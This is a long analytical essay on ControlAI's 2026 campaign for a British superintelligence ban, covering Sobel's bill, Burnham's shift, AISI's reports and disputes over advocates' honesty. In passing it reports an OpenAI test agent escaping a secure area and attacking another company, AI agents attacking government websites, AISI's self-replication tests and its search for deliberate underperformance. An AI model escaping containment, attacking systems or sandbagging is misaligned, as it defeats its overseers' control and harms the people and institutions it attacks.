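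Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, among the signatories. By May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed the milder statement. About three quarters as many were willing to endorse an outright ban, though they were not necessarily the same people. The action the commenter called "fake" therefore seems to have been a step towards something more serious, at least for many lawmakers.

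Sobel partly answers the critic, who had doubted that any MP spent much time on AI takeover. Sobel argued for an international prohibition in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), and the following year he tabled NC12, wrote another article for the campaign and introduced the bill. He is still only one MP, far short of the "many" the critic asked for.

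None of this has produced a law. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely pass without the government's support, and the government had refused to back this one on the day Sobel introduced it. The government was still "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Narayan later gave another reason for not backing a bill, saying that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said the minister was overstating the law. Copyright holders can sue a developer who copies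 their work without permission, but copyright law doesn't forbid anyone to build a model.

ControlAI had put most of its effort into backbenchers and peers, who couldn't overrule ministers on this bill. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. These figures don't prove that lobbying caused the refusal, since meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

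### Canada and the United States

ControlAI's method has also secured meetings outside Britain. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and the comparison credits this work with several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, with slightly more than one full-time employee, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. These figures, from spring 2026, are a fair reply to the claim that only British politicians will listen. But they measure attention and information, the first two steps of Alfour's pipeline, and give little indication of how many of those lawmakers agreed.

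In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that goes further than Sobel's. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on bans like Sobel's, but there is much less evidence that it shaped this bill than that it shaped the British one. If Sanders and Casar reached the idea mostly by themselves, politicians can propose a ban without ControlAI's influence, which makes it harder to judge how much credit ControlAI deserves in Britain.

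### What moved the prime minister?

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing "a dangerous tipping point", at which it might improve itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and bad actors can't get hold of the technology. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

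This was a large change from ten months earlier, when the government was telling peers that people disagreed about whether superintelligence was even achievable. It also brought the government closer to ControlAI's supporters, who had asked for AI to be on the G20 agenda. But Burnham didn't propose to ban superintelligence, and his guardrails are principles for other countries to agree on. The government's closest step to the binding regulation in ControlAI's statement is a clause it added to the cyber bill in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The government presented it as protection against cyberattacks that use AI, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill had still not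 become law at the end of November.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the government's account of Burnham's change of tone, doesn't mention ControlAI. It attributes the change to his conversations with AISI and the heads of AI labs. He had just spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. AISI had also sent him a letter, which he asked it to publish. In the letter, AISI's leaders wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI might become too capable for anyone to control, though they were highly uncertain about this. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, made the danger less abstract.

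The pressure had been growing since the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another AI company. By early October, AI agents had reportedly attacked or tried to attack government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese writes that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, made the wider public aware of superintelligence. IBTimes UK put his warning in the headline of its report on the letter from MPs and peers, *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Some of the pressure for new laws came from other sources, such as Parliament's human rights committee, which called for a comprehensive AI bill that same month, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

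ControlAI had collected its 112 signatures, and Sobel had tabled NC12, months before the July incident or Coxon's resignation, so neither event can explain those results, though the deepfake scandal that García Martínez mentions may have helped. ControlAI clearly contributed to Sobel's bill, because it wrote the text. The size of the September letter is harder to explain, because ControlAI had spent almost two years briefing lawmakers and the news had just made the subject urgent. There is direct evidence that AISI influenced Burnham's speech, but only circumstantial evidence that ControlAI did. MPs ControlAI had briefed may have made it easier for him to speak so plainly, but he had already given AI a higher priority on taking office, when he appointed an AI minister to attend Cabinet.

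## Is safety work at labs and evaluators a way of avoiding the issue?

Alfour accuses AISI, whose letter helped to change Burnham's tone, of avoiding the issue. He told his first critic that government institutes like AISI, private evaluators and cautious policy groups were "central examples" of organisations that had worked to avoid talking about extinction. He makes two criticisms, either of which could be true without the other. He says their silence is dishonest, and he suspects that AI companies have absorbed the people who might have opposed them.

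### A duty to speak

The critic objected that the essay made everyone who works on a lab safety team, at an evaluator or at a moderate policy group look "somehow morally corrupt". He said that to justify this, Alfour would have to show that ControlAI's methods clearly did more good than extra funding for AISI, better tests or technical work on catching AI systems that misbehave. He thought that question was still unsettled.

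Alfour answered that many people value honesty for its own sake. To them, he wrote, anyone who believes in extinction risk and works at an AI policy organisation is dishonest unless they make the belief "abundantly clear". He suspected the critic of excusing silence by judging it only by its results. He added that other people had felt a duty to speak but kept quiet because they heard that honesty would fail, and he offered ControlAI's signatures as proof that this fear was groundless.

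Alfour had made this argument before in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an October 2023 forum post he wrote with Leahy and signed as Gabe. The post argued that many people who met the idea of a halt with a "but" publicly backed something milder, such as responsible scaling policies, because they feared losing influence. When campaigners did ask for a halt, politicians told them that most of the safety community disagreed. Leahy and Alfour called these people's public stance lying, since it predictably gave others false beliefs. They argued that a person should be honest even when honesty seems to raise the chance of doom.

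In a popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that hiding a belief may mislead people, but few would call it a lie, and that asking for second best isn't dishonest at all. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. ControlAI does much the same when it asks MPs to sign a statement about binding regulation while openly seeking a ban.

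In a sequel, *On lies and liars*, Alfour defined a lie as any communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes, including by omission or accident. But he allowed that some lies are justified, such as misleading a murderer who comes to the door asking for your friend. A think tank's adviser could claim the same excuse for staying silent about extinction, since silence might save many lives if blunt talk made lawmakers reject every safeguard. Alfour's answer is that rules like "Don't misrepresent your beliefs" are very hard to beat, and that people think they know better than the rule more often than they do. His argument therefore depends partly on results, because it assumes that people often mispredict the effects of their own silence. The advisers' mistaken forecast about British politicians supports him here.

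The duty is most convincing for people who advise politicians. If an adviser mainly fears extinction but talks only about cyberattacks, the lawmaker will misunderstand why the adviser came. An engineer who publishes a paper on the inner workings of a neural network misleads nobody by leaving extinction out. People in either job can meet the duty by saying what they believe, without resigning. Alfour has good grounds to criticise the honesty of what some evaluators and think tanks tell the public, but this doesn't make their work a form of avoidance.

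### What AISI's report leaves out

Alfour gave the critic an example, writing that if AISI's staff mainly care about extinction risk, it is bad that the institute's trends report doesn't mention that risk.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems. It never uses the word "extinction", though its reference list includes the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. A section on loss of control warns that, in the worst case, AI's unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems", a possibility it says many experts take seriously. AISI's evidence includes tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent.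 AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models that deliberately underperformed without prompting, and found none.

Alfour is therefore right about the omission, but AISI did not avoid the subject altogether. It told readers that people might permanently lose control of AI, but left them to infer that everyone might then die.

AISI had a reason to be reserved. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report describes what today's systems can and cannot do, and nobody can measure the probability of extinction in a test. But AISI had already gone beyond its measurements when it described the worst case, so it could have said a little more about the possible deaths. Alfour's accusation also depends on what AISI's staff privately believe. He offers no evidence of that, and a government report gives the institution's position rather than its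 writers' private views.

The institute has since become blunter. In its November letter to Burnham, it wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read passages of the letter aloud to MPs (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

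### The quarrel over deepfakes

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought ControlAI had an honesty problem of its own. He wrote in the comments that its deepfake campaign had exaggerated the danger, cited "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and offered "vibes" instead of arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, because he doubted its staff thought deepfakes were so terrible and suspected they mostly wanted to slow AI down. He offered to argue that, if there were no extinction risk, regulating AI heavily because of deepfakes would do more harm than good.

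Alfour replied by quoting the campaign's web page, which warned that people use deepfakes for sexual abuse, fraud and harassment, and that anyone can fake a person's likeness from one photo or their voice from a ten-second clip. He said these were arguments, written for the public and not for LessWrong, and that ControlAI had set out the full case in a separate report. He then asked Habryka how serious he thought ControlAI considered deepfakes, and how serious the campaign had made them look. If the two differed greatly, Alfour could see why Habryka felt misled. If not, he thought Habryka simply felt bad about the campaign, and said he didn't much care about that, but he invited Habryka to make his case against regulation. Another commenter wrote that Alfour's tone suggested he had forgotten that Habryka and the first critic were his allies and were trying to help him see himself more clearly.

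Alfour's question to Habryka was a good one, because it applies his own definition of a lie. Habryka didn't name a misleading statistic, and he presented the charge of bad faith as a guess. But Alfour didn't say how serious ControlAI thought deepfakes were, which could have settled much of the matter. He writes in his essay that the early campaigns were there to "get things going funding-wise". If ControlAI chose deepfakes mainly to raise money, or to slow AI down, some of the campaign's supporters will have misjudged what ControlAI cared about. Under the definition in *On lies and liars*, that could be a lie even if every sentence on the page was true. However, ControlAI had also talked publicly about extinction in this period, so it was hardly hiding its main concern.

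Alfour admits that ControlAI once worked in the way he now condemns, but he treats its deepfake campaign as an inefficient use of time and denies that it was misleading. He is less forgiving of other groups that work on current issues while fearing extinction, though many of them could give the same explanation about funding.

### Have the labs absorbed the community?

The best evidence for absorption is the history of a method for training AI on human judgements, which Christiano, Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. The researchers wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody can write down as a formula, which is part of the alignment problem. OpenAI later used the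 method to turn its language models into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT, whose success in 2022 set off a commercial race. Christiano has defended the work, arguing that companies could have done nearly as well with cruder methods and that researchers needed a simple technique before they could study harder problems.

The community also helped to fund Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on extinction risk, led its first big investment round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried led the next. Anthropic now uses AI to speed up its own research. METR, which had access to internal data, found that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's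 head of UK and Ireland told MPs in a letter that the company broadly agrees (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic is therefore among the companies developing automated AI research, one of the abilities ControlAI wants governments to prohibit.

The labs also have ties to government. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister.

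All this shows that people who feared a catastrophe helped to build the industry, and that the industry now recruits influential people. It is weaker evidence that ties to the labs keep anyone quiet. Tallinn had a stake in Anthropic when he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The heads of three frontier labs also signed the statement on extinction that ControlAI shows to MPs.

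In *On lies and liars*, Alfour gave a subtler account of how absorption might work, in which honest newcomers join a group and raise reasonable concerns. Changing course would be hard, so the group finds a plausible answer instead, and over the years it keeps the most effective answers. The newcomers get a polished reply to every doubt, believe they have thought the matter through, and start repeating the group's position to outsiders without anyone having to threaten or bribe them.

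This could well happen in a lab's safety team. But Alfour admits that it happens in every group, so it could happen at ControlAI too. It is also hard for outsiders to tell a researcher who has absorbed the company's excuses from one who changed their mind after hearing a good argument.

### Where campaigners get their evidence

Alfour's first critic based a more practical objection on one of ControlAI's own successes, a speech on superintelligence by the MP Ben Lake. Lake spent much of it on experiments in which Apollo Research saw worrying behaviour from AI models. The critic therefore remarked that people at evaluators were "not that useless even from your perspective".

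Another commenter, who admired the DIP, used this to argue for dividing the labour. A good physicist should probably study how models work, a good economist should study what AI will do to the economy, and people who speak well should talk to politicians. The commenter argued that without the technical work, a lab could tell lawmakers that researchers hadn't tried much yet and that nobody knew whether AI was dangerous. Because of that work, campaigners can point to the methods researchers tried and the failures they found. The commenter agreed that the Spectre was one way to go wrong, but thought it was also a mistake to value only one's own kind of work.

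The events of 2026 support this view. On 7 September, the AI minister told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the latest models well ahead of that trend (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He took the figure from AISI's tests, and also described incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in which AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend. The government was now using the labs' own disclosures as part of its case for taking the danger seriously.

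Evidence only helps if people act on it, though. AISI published its trends report in December 2025, and the next month the government was still telling peers that nobody agreed on what superintelligence was. Evaluators also depend on the companies they test. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that it rests on voluntary cooperation. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that such cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. ControlAI had made a similar complaint about plans that rely on evaluators. The MPs concluded that Britain needs legal powers to go with the tests, including a power to halt a model's release, but not that the testing was a distraction.

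Alfour could accept all this and still say that the community has its priorities wrong, because campaigners may need some evaluators but not several researchers for every advocate. In his essay he goes further and tells donors that the other projects don't work.

### Speaking out from inside

In 2023 Leahy and Gabe imagined how honesty might spread. Open Philanthropy and Christiano's research non-profit would announce that in a sane world all progress towards AGI should stop. Safety staff at the labs would repeat this in public, and then any lab leaders who agreed would do the same. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter with a weaker message. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were asking a government to prepare to slow the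 industry their livelihoods depend on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ties to labs simply silence people. But they asked only for the ability to slow one kind of development, not for an end to all progress towards AGI, and their ties might explain why they asked for so little.

Jacob Coxon went much further when he quit Anthropic in September. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" and told the BBC there was a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future if development continued at its current pace. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reports that other people in the tech industry disputed this. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, invited Coxon to give evidence to MPs. The witness list for the committee's session on 13 October, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), doesn't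 include him, but includes the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI.

Coxon's case supports both sides. He spoke this plainly as he was leaving, and he said that people still inside the companies were "genuinely frightened", which fits Alfour's suspicion that lab jobs discourage candour. But his warning carried weight because he had worked at Anthropic. García Martínez has to rely on a list of famous signatories for authority before she can talk to an MP about extinction, while Coxon had his own. If everyone who feared superintelligence had refused to work at a lab, there would be no such witnesses. Lab work has this benefit only if some of the people who do it eventually speak out, and there is no way to count those who never will.

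Amodei's position has changed as well. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe complained that he presented a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. In September 2026 he called on companies to "pace the frontier", and in a later essay he proposed five principles for legislation. One would keep humans involved by limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He still opposes a general pause. Byrne cited Amodei's warnings when he summoned AISI's director to Parliament, along with Coxon's resignation and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so a lab's chief executive helped put the danger on MPs' agenda.

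Amodei may sincerely think a pause would fail, or he may prefer rules that a leading company can live with. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) recommends taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become cover for entrenching American labs. White's letter shows a clearer conflict. The business committee had asked about the passages redacted from METR's report, and Anthropic refused to show them to MPs. White wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could also help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. MPs cannot tell whether the commercial reason or the safety reason mattered more.
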